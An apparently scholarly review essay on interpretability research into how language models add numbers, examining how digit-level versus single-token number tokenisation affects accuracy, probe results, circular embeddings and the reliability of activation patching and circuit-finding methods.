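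| Operands | Answer | Whole answer right | Hundreds right | Tens right | Ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Single token | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Single tokens | Digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Single tokens | Single token | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

In the last row, the model got the ones digit right in 85.7% of problems and the whole answer right in 85.3%, so nearly every wrong answer had a wrong ones digit. The ones digit is the easiest for a model that writes digits separately. The models that used single tokens for both the operands and the answer got the hundreds digit right far more often than the ones digit, so many of their wrong answers were close to the correct answer.

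### Is it the answer that matters?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the tokens of the answer drive the difference and that those of the operands hardly matter. Their explanation starts from the loss. When the answer is one token, the loss for this problem is

$$L = -\log p(578).$$

It depends only on the probability of the correct token. A model that puts the remaining probability on 579 has the same loss as one that puts it on 123, so the loss doesn't indicate which digits were right. When the answer consists of digits, in the reversed order of this experiment, the loss has a separate term for each:

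$$L = -\log p(8) - \log p(7 \mid 8) - \log p(5 \mid 8, 7).$$

Random guessing gets a three-digit answer right once in 1,000 attempts, whether the answer is a single token or one token per digit. But with one token per digit, the model makes three choices among ten digits, and training corrects each choice separately.

The training curves support this account. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, models whose answers were split into digits learned quickly and reliably across seeds, while models with single-token answers did not. Baeumel and colleagues found similar curves however they split the operands.

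The scores in the table are harder to reconcile with it. Changing the answer from digits to a single token lowers the score by 0.072, averaged over the two kinds of operand. Changing the operands in the same way lowers it by 0.075, averaged over the two kinds of answer. Either change alone lowers the score only slightly (0.011 for the answer, 0.014 for the operands), but both together lower it by 0.147. When the answer is a single token, using digit operands instead of single-token operands raises the score from 0.853 to 0.989.

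One possible reason is that a model can learn how numbers are built from digits if either the operands or the answer is split. Split operands present 347 as 3, 4 and 7, and a split answer lets training correct each digit separately. When both are single tokens, 347 and 348 start out as unrelated symbols, and the model has to learn from the examples that they are consecutive.

The comparison of training curves doesn't rule this out. Baeumel and colleagues publish curves for every setting, but they compare the combinations at the setting above, which they call the best. All ten selected checkpoints from the two mixed combinations used a learning rate ten times higher. Similar curves at one setting don't show that the combinations behave alike at the settings where the mixed models scored highest.

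The 0.853 is uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues say they selected the most accurate checkpoints, and they report accuracy on the same 500 problems used for that selection, which tends to inflate every score. Also, three of the five checkpoints with single tokens on both sides have the same learning rate, weight decay, seed and step count as three of the all-digit checkpoints. Two independent selections are unlikely to match this closely, so the list may contain a copying error, or these may not be the best checkpoints of their kind.

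In a second experiment, Baeumel and colleagues repeated the training with numbers in their usual order and selected four checkpoints per combination. When every number is a single token, digit order can't matter, because reversing 347 only swaps one arbitrary symbol for another. That combination was therefore the same task in both experiments, but its average score in the repeat was 0.899, which differs from the first by 0.046. This difference gives an idea of how much seeds and checkpoint selection can shift the averages.

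The other averages in the repeat were 1.000 for both combinations with digit answers and 0.957 for digit operands with a single-token answer. The effect of the answer's tokenisation was again 0.072, but the effect of the operands' tokenisation fell to 0.029. The answer's tokenisation therefore has the steadier effect on accuracy. The operands' tokenisation also seems to matter when the answer is a single token, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

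### The minimal computation hypothesis

Baeumel and colleagues also propose the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model computes what its current output token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. A probe at the equals sign should therefore find all three digits of the answer in a model that writes `578` as one token, but only the first in one that writes each digit as a separate token.

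They tested this on the ones-first models, using 5,000 further problems to train and test linear probes on the residual stream at the equals sign. In models with digit answers, the probes recovered the ones digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. In models with single-token answers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. How the operands were split made little difference.

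In models with single-token operands and answers, a linear probe had trouble with the ones digit, but a probe with a hidden layer did much better. The ones digit therefore seems to be present but hard to decode linearly, though these models also got it wrong more often. In models with single-token operands and digit answers, the stronger probe recovered the later digits above chance in two middle layers, but not in the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the probe itself was computing these digits from the operands. The probes show which digits are easy to decode, and a digit they miss could still be present.

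The statement that later digits go unrewarded also needs qualification, because the loss on the second answer token depends on everything its position reads, including the vectors at the equals sign. Training can therefore adjust the computation at the equals sign to help with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching, meaning that the model computes something useless for the current token because it will help with a later one. Their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones.

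To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models in which the loss at one position was not used to adjust the computation at earlier positions. They found clear evidence of pre-caching in an artificial task. Language models trained on text fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis better, although pre-caching increased with model size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 2, where linear predictors of tokens up to five places ahead relied less on features associated with pre-caching than on features that served the current token.

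In ones-first addition, a model can read both operands again when it writes the tens digit, so it gains nothing by pre-caching that digit at the equals sign. The probe results fit the minimal computation hypothesis, but they come from a task in which pre-caching would hardly help.

### Most significant digit first

This changes when the experiment is repeated in the usual digit order. The model still has to write only one digit at the equals sign, but it is now the hundreds digit, which may depend on a carry from the right. Baeumel and colleagues expected the later digits to become partly readable, because the model can't get the first digit right without information about them. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in the last layer of models with digit answers.

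| Operands | Tens digit, ones-first order | Tens digit, usual order | Last digit to be written, ones-first order | Last digit to be written, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Single tokens | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

All four figures rose, and the tens digit, which comes next, was easier to read than the ones digit. Baeumel and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis that the later digits are readable because the first digit depends on them.

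However, the two rows differ greatly, even though both kinds of model output the same digit tokens and the selected checkpoints of both scored 1.000. This suggests that the answer's tokens alone don't determine what a model computes.

The split of the operands changed what the probes could find at the equals sign. The lower figures fit a model that computes the carry and little else. Given only whether the tens produce a carry, a probe would get the tens digit right a little under 20% of the time, because large digits are more common when there is no carry and small ones when there is. The 29% for digit operands is not far above that. The 69% and 56% for single-token operands suggest that the model has computed much of the full sum before it outputs anything. Adding two whole-number vectors may be easier than extracting a carry from them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

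In roughly 20 of the 500 test problems, the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry from the ones has to pass through them. A model that ignored the ones would get the first digit of the answer wrong in many of these problems. The small digit-level models had perfect scores, so digit-level tokenisation doesn't by itself limit a model to the one-digit lookahead found in pretrained models, at least for three-digit numbers and a model trained only on addition.

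### Why multi-token addition involves remainders

Fu and colleagues studied the embeddings that models acquire when they learn to add. Their argument concerns numbers cut into three-digit chunks. Number the chunks from the right, so that

$$a = a_0 + 1000\,a_1 + 1000^2 a_2,$$

and likewise for the second operand $b$ and the answer $c$. The two rightmost chunks add up to at most 999 + 999 = 1998. If the total is below 1000, it is the answer's rightmost chunk. If it is 1000 or more, the chunk is the total minus 1000, and 1 carries to the left. The next pair, together with that carry, adds up to at most 1999, so the same rule applies again. In general,

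$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad \gamma_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + \gamma_i}{1000} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry into chunk $i$, always 0 or 1, and $\gamma_0 = 0$. The expression "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1000.

In 231734 + 124514, the rightmost three-digit chunks, 734 and 514, add up to 1248. The model must write `248` and carry 1 into the other chunk, which becomes 231 + 124 + 1 = 356. It must also write `248` when the rightmost chunks are 134 and 114, because chunk totals that differ by 1000 need the same token.

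A circular representation automatically drops the thousands from a sum. On a dial with 1,000 positions, turning 734 steps and then 514 more makes 1248 steps, which passes zero once and stops at 248. A smaller dial also works if its size divides 1000. A dial with ten positions tracks the last digit, which is 8 for both 1248 and 248. A dial with seven positions fails, because dividing 1248 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, while dividing 248 by 7 leaves 3. Multi-token addition therefore favours embeddings that record remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10, but not by 7. In these models, this affects the embeddings directly, because the network uses the same vector to read a token and to score it as the next output.

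In single-token addition, every sum is at most 999, so the total never has to wrap around. The equation $a + b = c$ holds in ordinary arithmetic and also modulo 1000 or any larger number, and the training data can't favour one of these over another. A model could still use last digits, but it could also place numbers along a line, represent them modulo some other number or memorise the answers.

The formula is exact when the chunks of both operands and of the answer cover the same places, as they do for nine-digit operands with a nine-digit sum. Fu and colleagues also trained on shorter operands and used Llama 3's tokeniser, which splits numbers from the left. In a sum such as 8302 + 3529 = 11831, the last answer token, `31`, is still a remainder, now after division by 100, but it no longer comes from a single pair of operand tokens. The first answer token is also a special case, because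 the operand chunks that produce it need no wrapping unless they add up to 1000 or more.

### Nine digits and three digits

To test the argument, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on addition alone. In one task the operands had one to nine digits. In the other, all operands and sums were between 0 and 999, so each was a single token. They trained each model on three billion tokens, again with the loss only on the answer. They used two optimisers (procedures for updating the weights), AdamW and Muon, with two random seeds per optimiser.

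They then trained linear probes to predict remainders from the embeddings, and used Fourier analysis to measure how strongly the embeddings repeat at regular intervals as the numbers run from 0 to 999. The probes are the stricter test, because embeddings can repeat every ten numbers and still vary so much in other ways that a linear classifier can't sort them by last digit.

On the nine-digit task, both optimisers produced the same sharp Fourier peaks. The probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The models learned smoothly and solved new addition problems with nearly perfect accuracy. In a related test, Fu and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a circle and predicted each number's last digit from its angle with 84% accuracy.

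On the three-digit task, the results depended on the optimiser and the seed. Muon produced Fourier peaks at intervals unrelated to those remainders. One AdamW run showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new problems long after training starts, which Fu and colleagues date to between 1.6 and 2 billion tokens. The other AdamW run never fully learned its training problems and did no better than chance on new ones. In the three-digit models, linear probes stayed near chance and the circular test reached 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

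Results in other number bases complicate the explanation. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. The base-10 models produced readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 models for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 models produced none, although their answers wrap around in the same way and the argument about dials would predict remainders for 2, 4, 8 and 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers without a common factor, 2 × 5 and 3 × 5, while 16 is not. A base-10 model can therefore work out the remainders for 2 and 5 separately and combine them, but a base-16 model cannot split the problem this way. If this is right, multi-token numbers are not enough to produce readable remainders, and the base also matters.

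### Too few problems, or single tokens?

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks also differ in the number of distinct problems. Only 500,500 pairs of numbers have a sum of at most 999, and the three-digit models went through them about 1,000 times, which makes memorisation workable. A nine-digit model would almost never be trained on the same pair twice. The three-digit models may have failed to develop orderly embeddings because they could memorise the answers, regardless of their tokeniser.

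Fu and colleagues trained two models on six-digit addition, which has hundreds of billions of possible problems. One model's tokeniser cut numbers into three-digit chunks, so a six-digit number took two tokens. The other's gave most numbers a single token. The model with three-digit chunks developed the Fourier peaks and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, but the single-token model developed neither. Both learned the same task, so a shortage of distinct problems can't explain the difference.

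However, the two models also differ in how much training each number token's embedding gets. A tokeniser with a token for every six-digit number needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so for the same number of problems, each three-digit token appears roughly 2,000 times as often as each six-digit one. Fu and colleagues describe the embeddings of the two models but not how accurately the models added. If the model with single-token numbers never learned to add, its disordered embeddings would be weak evidence of how a successful model represents numbers.

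The experiments by Baeumel and colleagues partly fill this gap. Their models with single tokens on both sides faced the same range of problems as Fu's three-digit models and got most of them right, but a circular probe at the equals sign failed to recover the digits of the answer. The same probe succeeded in the models with digit operands and a single-token answer, which also never have to wrap a total around. Small models can evidently learn single-token addition without arranging the answer's digits in circles, and digit operands may be enough to produce circles even when the model doesn't have to compute remainders. Fu and colleagues could not have detected the second effect, because they always changed the tokens of the operands and the answer together.

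### Do the results extend to pretrained models?

Neither study shows how Llama 3 or Gemma 2 learned to add. The disorder in Fu's three-digit models doesn't carry over to pretrained models with single-token numbers, since a linear probe reads the last digit from Llama 3 8B's embeddings perfectly. Fu and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text, where the words and other numbers around a number give clues to its structure. A model trained only on equations doesn't get these clues.

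Baeumel and colleagues argue that their principle holds at any scale, because training on text always applies the loss to one output token at a time, but their main uncertainty is how large the effect would be. Unlike their experiment, pretraining also applies the loss to the operands. Later training stages may reward a complete solution instead of each token, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can work out a carry before it writes the first digit of the answer.

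*Modular Arithmetic* found separate groups of neurons for all three answer digits in large models with multi-digit tokens, but mainly one group in large digit-level models, as the minimal computation hypothesis predicts. This evidence is indirect because each model splits its operands and answers in the same way, so the difference could come from either.

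## Why do circuit-finding methods mislead on multi-token numbers?

Mueller and colleagues left Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 out of their comparison of circuit-finding methods on arithmetic because both models give every digit its own token. The methods would still run on such models, but their scores would not measure the same thing. Activation patching compares two answers, swaps activations position by position and usually measures the outcome in one forward pass. Each step relies on an operand or an answer being a single token.

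### Answers that begin with the same token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the effect measure that later arithmetic studies adopted. They store a component's activation from one problem, with answer $r$, and patch it into a run on a second problem, with answer $r'$. The component's indirect effect can be written as

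$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1,$$

where $P$ is a token's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. The first ratio grows when the patch makes the stored problem's answer more likely, the second when it makes the original answer less likely. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use the same measure with the labels $r$ and $r'$ exchanged.

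Suppose the model runs on 347 + 231 = 578 and the stored activation comes from 347 + 215 = 562. In Llama 3, a patch might lower the probability of `578` from 0.95 to 0.05 and raise that of `562` from 0.001 to 0.9. The two ratios are then 900 for `562` and 19 for `578`, which gives an effect of 458.5.

In Gemma 2, both answers begin with `5`, so $r$ and $r'$ are the same token in the first pass. If $p$ and $p^*$ are its probabilities before and after the patch, the measure becomes

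$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p^*}{p} + \frac{p}{p^*}\right) - 1 = \frac{(p^* - p)^2}{2\,p\,p^*}.$$

A patch that switches the model completely from 578 to 562 leaves the probability of `5` unchanged, so its effect is 0. A patch that disrupts the model and halves the probability of `5` has an effect of 0.25, and so does one that doubles it. The measure therefore captures how much the probability of `5` changed, but not whether the answer moved towards 562.

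Other measures also fail when the two answers share a token. Stolfo and colleagues tried summing the changes in log probability, but the two changes then cancel exactly. The logit difference is zero because it subtracts the logit of `5` from itself. On a set of such pairs, faithfulness would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Stolfo and colleagues created the same situation in a control experiment. They paired problems with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to distinguish components that carry the result from those that carry only the operands. In GPT-J, the later MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed, but only 4.4% when they were equal. They concluded that these MLPs produce the result. In Gemma 2, two problems with the results 578 and 562 would unintentionally create the control condition.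 Even an MLP that produces the `5` would look unimportant, because it produces the same `5` for both problems.

This would happen often, since two random problems with three-digit operands and a three-digit sum have answers with the same first digit about one time in six. The other pairs are usable, but only for comparing hundreds digits. For example, *Modular Arithmetic* pairs 347 + 231 = 578 with 261 + 512 = 773. In Llama 3, the four possible mixes of these answers' digits (578, 573, 778 and 773) are separate tokens, so the experimenter can tell when a patch changes only the ones digit and gives 573. In Gemma 2, the first pass shows only whether the answer begins with `5` or `7`.

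Restricting the answer to one token removes the problem, because different results are then different tokens. Restricting only the operands is not enough. In Gemma 2, 7 + 8 = 15 and 9 + 9 = 18 have single-token operands, but both answers begin with `1`. Stolfo and colleagues therefore allowed only single-digit results when they tested LLaMA 7B, whose tokeniser splits numbers into digits. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how models learn from examples to add one to every sum, limited its Gemma-2 9B experiments to numbers from 0 to 9.

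### Operands of different lengths

Patching by position assumes that the same position has the same role in both prompts. In a digit-level model, this assumption fails when an operand has one digit fewer in one prompt than in the other, because every later token shifts by one position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = |
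| Second prompt | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = | |

Patching position 3 from the second prompt into the first replaces the activation of a ones digit with that of a plus sign. Position 8, where the model writes its answer, has no counterpart in the second prompt. Any effect could therefore come from disrupting the prompt's structure rather than from changing the operand. Prompts of equal length can also be misaligned. For example, 47 + 231 and 231 + 47 both take seven tokens, but the plus sign is in a different position in each.

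Averaging activations over many prompts is also unreliable when token positions don't line up. To measure faithfulness, Nikankin and colleagues replace each component outside the circuit with its mean activation at that position over all their arithmetic prompts. This works because every prompt has four tokens: an operand, the operator, the other operand and the equals sign. If operands were split into digits and varied in length, the mean at position 3 would mix activations from digits and plus signs.

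Many automatic methods avoid the alignment problem by adding up each component's or edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that raises the logit difference by 5 at an operand's last digit and lowers it by 5 at the plus sign gets a total of 0, so the method discards it. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of eight positions gets a total of 8 and outranks an edge with an effect of 6 at only one position.

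Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of both errors by ranking the edges of GPT-2 Small on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Allowing scores of opposite sign to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used different subsets of the data. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. They did not test arithmetic, but longer numbers add positions over which both errors can build up.

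*InversionView* (2024), which introduces a method for reading information from activations, explains why there is no simple fix when the relevant positions change from input to input. A researcher can either define one circuit for all inputs, which hides how the positions differ, or define a separate circuit for each input, which takes much more computation and leaves many circuits to reconcile.

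If the wording of the prompt is fixed, single-token operands remove the misalignment. Giving every operand the same number of digits also removes it, as *Modular Arithmetic* does for Gemma 2 9B, so the single-token restriction is not necessary here. Matching the number of tokens is not enough with Llama 3's chunks. The numbers 8302 and 83021 both take two tokens, but the first token, 830, counts tens in 8302 and hundreds in 83021.

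Restricting only the answer to a single token leaves the operands misaligned, but it provides one position at which prompts can be compared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, whose prompts differ greatly in length. Its analysis uses only the final position, where the model writes a single-token answer in all three formats.

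### Patching one digit of an operand

Even with perfect alignment, a single position in a digit-level model holds only part of an operand. Suppose the model runs on 347 + 231 = 578 and the stored activations come from 582 + 231 = 813. Patching the first operand's digits in the earliest layers, before attention has combined them, in effect gives the model a new number as input.

| Digits patched | First operand in effect | Sum | First digit of the answer |
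|---|---|---|---|
| None | 347 | 578 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 547 | 778 | 7 |
| Tens | 387 | 618 | 6 |
| Ones | 342 | 573 | 5 |
| All three | 582 | 813 | 8 |

No single patch produces the 8 used to measure the effect. Patching the hundreds or tens digit creates a hybrid operand whose sum is the answer to neither problem. Patching the ones digit changes the sum but not its first digit, so this position appears not to matter.

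The same patches can have different results in later layers. Štefánik and colleagues could read the earlier chunks of a number from its last token in Llama 3.2 1B. If Gemma 2 gathers digits in a similar way, patching the position of the 4 after the digits have been gathered will change little, while patching the position of the 7 might bring in most or all of 582. Patching one position in every layer may therefore produce a hybrid, no change or the whole counterfactual operand, depending on the layer.

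*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) measures how much the choice of patched content affects the result in a small transformer trained on multiplication. In one test, the patch was meant to replace a carry of 5 with a carry of 10. When the patch used stored activations from matched examples, the answer digit changed to the one the new carry implied in 85% to 95% of cases. When it used the average activation of an unmatched group, the digit changed this way in only about 10% of cases, because the average also brought in information about the sum of the digits in that column.

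Mueller and colleagues encountered a failure of this kind when they searched for the carry in two-digit addition. In one example, they run the model on 17 + 25 = 42 and patch in the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero. If the patched features hold only the carry, the output should change to 32. They tried features at the last position and at the last token of the second operand. The best method overall produced the predicted output 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, but only 35% of the time in Gemma-2 2B. They describe the Gemma result as chance and think tokenisation probably explains the difference.

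That explanation is plausible but unproven. The models also differ in size, architecture and training, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that both may lack the kind of carry variable they looked for.

Restricting the operands to single tokens removes the hybrids, because each operand then occupies one position. Hybrids can still occur if only the answer is restricted. In 347 − 341 = 6, the answer is one token in Gemma 2, but patching one digit of 347 still makes a hybrid. Even with single-token operands, patching can give null results. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, information about the operands reaches the equals sign in Llama 3 8B at layers 15 and 16, so patching an operand's own position after that should have little effect.

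### Supplied and self-written digits

To study the later digits of an answer, a researcher has to choose which earlier answer tokens to give the model. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes teacher forcing, where the model reads the correct earlier tokens, as it does in training, from autoregressive generation, where it reads the tokens it has generated.

Digit-level models often miss the carry into the hundreds in 246 + 155 = 401 and start the answer with a 3. Under teacher forcing, the researcher can add the whole correct answer to the prompt and collect the predictions for all three digits in a single forward pass. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the later predictions then don't depend on what the model predicted earlier. The model might predict 3 for the first digit and, after reading the correct 4, predict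 0 and 1 for the others. These predictions form 301, which has two of the three digits right, but the model would seldom write 301 by itself. When it continues from its own 3, it tends to write 391.

The supplied 4 also reveals part of the solution. The hundreds digits add up to 3, so the tens must have produced a carry. The tens digits add up to only 9, so they must have received a carry from the ones, and the tens digit of the answer must be 0. A model can work this out without adding 6 and 5. A circuit for the tens digit may therefore contain components that read the carry from the supplied 4, and these components would be of no use if the model had started its answer with a 3.

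Letting the model write its own digits avoids this but mixes errors from several passes. If the model wrongly writes 3 first, the 9 in 391 counts as an error in the second pass. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) notes that models trained only on correct text may behave inconsistently when given their own output, especially tokens that were not in their training data. A low score on the tens digit could come from a missed carry in the first pass, poor addition in the second, or an unusual context.

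Patching makes it harder to choose which digits the model should continue from. If a patch changes the first digit of 578 from 5 to 7 and the model continues from the 7, a change in the tens digit may come from the patched component or from the new context. If the researcher supplies the 5 instead, the context stays constant, but the patched model continues from a digit it would not have written.

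A single-token answer removes the problem because there are no earlier answer digits. Single-token operands don't guarantee a single-token answer. For example, Llama 3 encodes 734 and 514 as one token each, but their sum, 1248, as two, `124` and `8`. Nikankin and colleagues therefore require both the operands and the result to be single tokens.

### Components that assemble digits or track the output position

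A model that reads 347 as three tokens needs components to combine the digits or to match digits by place value across the operands. A model that writes 578 as three tokens also needs components to track which digit comes next. A search for the addition circuit can include any of these components that affect the output.

High faithfulness would not reveal the mixture. It did not do so when Rai and colleagues found a single circuit from addition and box prompts together. Of that circuit's edges, 28% were also in both of the circuits they had found for the separate tasks, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the box circuit. They could sort the edges this way because they could run each task alone. Researchers can't do the same for Gemma 2 on 347 + 231, because the model must also handle the separate digits whenever it does the addition.

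The choice of counterfactual affects which of these components the method finds. A head that gathers an operand's digits carries 347 in one prompt and 582 in the other, so patching it has an effect. A component that signals "the tens digit comes next" has the same activation in both prompts if the answers have equal lengths, so patching it changes nothing. The method would find it if the researcher set activations to zero or paired prompts at different stages of the answer. Two studies of the same sums in the same model could therefore find different circuits because of their experimental designs.

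With single-token operands, the model doesn't need components to gather input digits, and with single-token answers, it doesn't need components to track the output position. Excluding both kinds of component therefore requires both restrictions. Nikankin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the rest of the prompt. They leave out the solved examples that Stolfo and colleagues included, so that the circuit contains only components directly linked to arithmetic.

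### Is digit assembly part of the arithmetic?

Leaving the handling of digits out of the circuit arguably removes part of what the researcher set out to explain. Gemma 2 has no token for 347, so a circuit without that step can't add 347 and 231. The single-token studies also include the processing of operands. Stolfo and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues both find strong effects in the first MLP at the operand positions and count it as part of the process. If turning the token `347` into a usable representation is part of arithmetic in Llama 3, then turning `3`, `4` and `7` into one seems to be part of arithmetic in Gemma 2.

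Llama 3 may also have to assemble digits internally. *Modular Arithmetic* found separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and ones digits of the model's answers, and something has to combine their outputs into the token `578`. The paper left identifying the components that do this to future work. On this evidence, the single-token restriction removes digit assembly from the input and the output sequence, but not necessarily from the network.

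Researchers can study one stage of a process without explaining all of it, if they limit their claims to that stage. Mueller and colleagues note that the counterfactual and the metric largely define the task a circuit explains. A circuit found using single-token prompts can support a claim about how Llama 3 8B adds two numbers once it has a vector for each.

This defence works for Llama 3, where each operand begins as one vector. Extending the claim to Gemma 2 assumes that it also combines each operand's digits into one vector before a similar addition stage. Gemma 2 might instead add digits with the same place value without representing 347 as a whole. It would then have no separate addition stage, and the claim would not apply.

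## How is the single-token restriction applied, and what does it leave out?

To apply the single-token restriction, researchers choose a model and a prompt format, limit the range of numbers, and often discard problems that the model gets wrong. Every step removes problems, and discarding wrong answers can remove more than the single-token limit does.

### Choosing a model

The restriction requires a model whose tokeniser has a single token for every number in an unbroken range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* uses three Llama models because their tokenisers have one token for every integer from 0 to 999. Rai and colleagues studied three models on four tasks, but ran the arithmetic task only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to avoid "confounding the discovered circuit with multi-token decoding behavior". They write that in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B the target label would be only a fragment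 of the answer, though this is wrong for two-digit answers in GPT-2.

They also required reasonable accuracy, which neither model achieved. GPT-2 solved none of the problems, and Qwen2.5 solved 28.6% of additions with two operands. The Qwen figure may be a poor measure of its ability to add. Its score rose to 34.9% with three operands, which should be harder, and to 85.0% when the prompt asked "What is the sum of 20 and 40?". With two other wordings it was below 20%. The form of the prompt, or the way of scoring the answer, seems to affect the score more than the sums do. If Qwen begins its answer with a space, for example, a scorer that reads only one token will mark it wrong.

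Leaving out two models limited the evidence on arithmetic. Rai and colleagues compared circuits across 136 pairs of prompt variants, but only five of those pairs involved arithmetic, all in one model.

### Checking numbers in the exact prompt

Three studies of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, give different upper limits for its single-token numbers. Stolfo and colleagues use 1 to 300 and state that larger integers split into several tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) puts the limit at 361 for numbers that follow a space. Nikankin and colleagues put it at 520.

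The leading space probably explains the gap between 361 and 520. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser, which has a token for every integer up to 521 when no space comes before it. A researcher who checked only numbers without a space could therefore include 362 in a prompt where it follows a space and takes two tokens. The limit of 300 is a round number below both 361 and 520. The sums in *MIB* go up to 198, so they are all single tokens in GPT-2 with or without a space.

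Spaces also matter at the end of the prompt. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studies how Llama 3 8B finishes three-digit additions, and ends every prompt with a space so that the answer starts at a token boundary. Llama 3's tokeniser makes the space before a number a separate token, so without the trailing space the model's next token might be a space instead of the sum. The same trailing space would cause problems in GPT-J, because the usual token for an answer in running text already includes the space.

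When every number is one token, any prompt can serve as the counterfactual for any other prompt of the same form. Rai and colleagues shuffle their problems and pair each with the next one on the list, for example 10 + 50 with 27 + 13.

### Ranges and reasons

| Study | Models | Operands | Answers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-J | 1–300 | 1–300 | Larger integers split into several tokens |
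| Nikankin and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0–300 | Single tokens, limit given as 1,000 | Efficiency, for the operand range |
| Nikankin and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B | 0–300 | Single tokens, limit given as 520 | Efficiency, for the operand range |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025 | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0–99 | 0–198 | Simplicity; answers fit one token in all three models |
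| Yan, February 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1–999 | 200–999 | The model's next token has to hold the whole three-digit answer |
| Rai and colleagues, May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Single tokens; examples have two digits | Single tokens | Keep multi-token decoding out of the circuit |
| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, July 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Single tokens (0–999) | 0–999 | Analyse neurons without the complications of multi-token numbers |

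Yan and Nikankin et al. write that Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers up to 1,000, while the other papers give the limit as 999. The lower figure is right, because Llama 3's number tokens have at most three digits. The difference doesn't affect Yan's results, because the sums go no higher than 999.

An experiment can use a much smaller range of numbers than the tokeniser allows. Nikankin and colleagues describe a range of 0 to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B, but use operands only up to 300 unless they say otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark stop at 99. They report that in GPT-J, the main direction along which number vectors vary has a sharp break at 100, which they take to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A result for two-digit operands may therefore not extend to a number like 347, even in a model where 347 is one token.

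### How many problems remain?

With operands from 0 to 999, there are 1,000,000 ordered pairs to add. A sum $s$ of at most 999 can arise in $s + 1$ ways, so the number of pairs with a single-token answer in Llama 3 is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{999}(s+1) = \frac{1000 \times 1001}{2} = 500{,}500.$$

For multiplication, a product $n$ can arise in as many ways as it has divisors. Adding up the divisor counts of the integers from 1 to 999 gives 7,053.

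| Operation | Pairs of operands up to 999 | Pairs with an answer from 0 to 999 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 50% |
| Subtraction | 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 50% |
| Multiplication, positive operands | 998,001 | 7,053 | 0.7% |
| Integer division, positive divisor | 999,000 | 999,000 | 100% |

The half of the additions that remains skews towards smaller operands, which average 333 instead of 499.5. Two operands of 500 or more never occur together, and the first operand is 900 or more in 1% of the remaining pairs, compared with 10% of all pairs. Carries into the hundreds fall slightly, from 49.5% to 44.5% of problems.

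A smaller range avoids this skew. If both operands range from 0 to 499, every sum fits in one Llama 3 token and all 250,000 pairs qualify. Kantamneni and Tegmark's range also avoids it, and they test all 10,000 of their pairs.

For subtraction, the rule removes every problem with a negative answer, because a minus sign would add a token. The first operand is therefore never smaller than the second.

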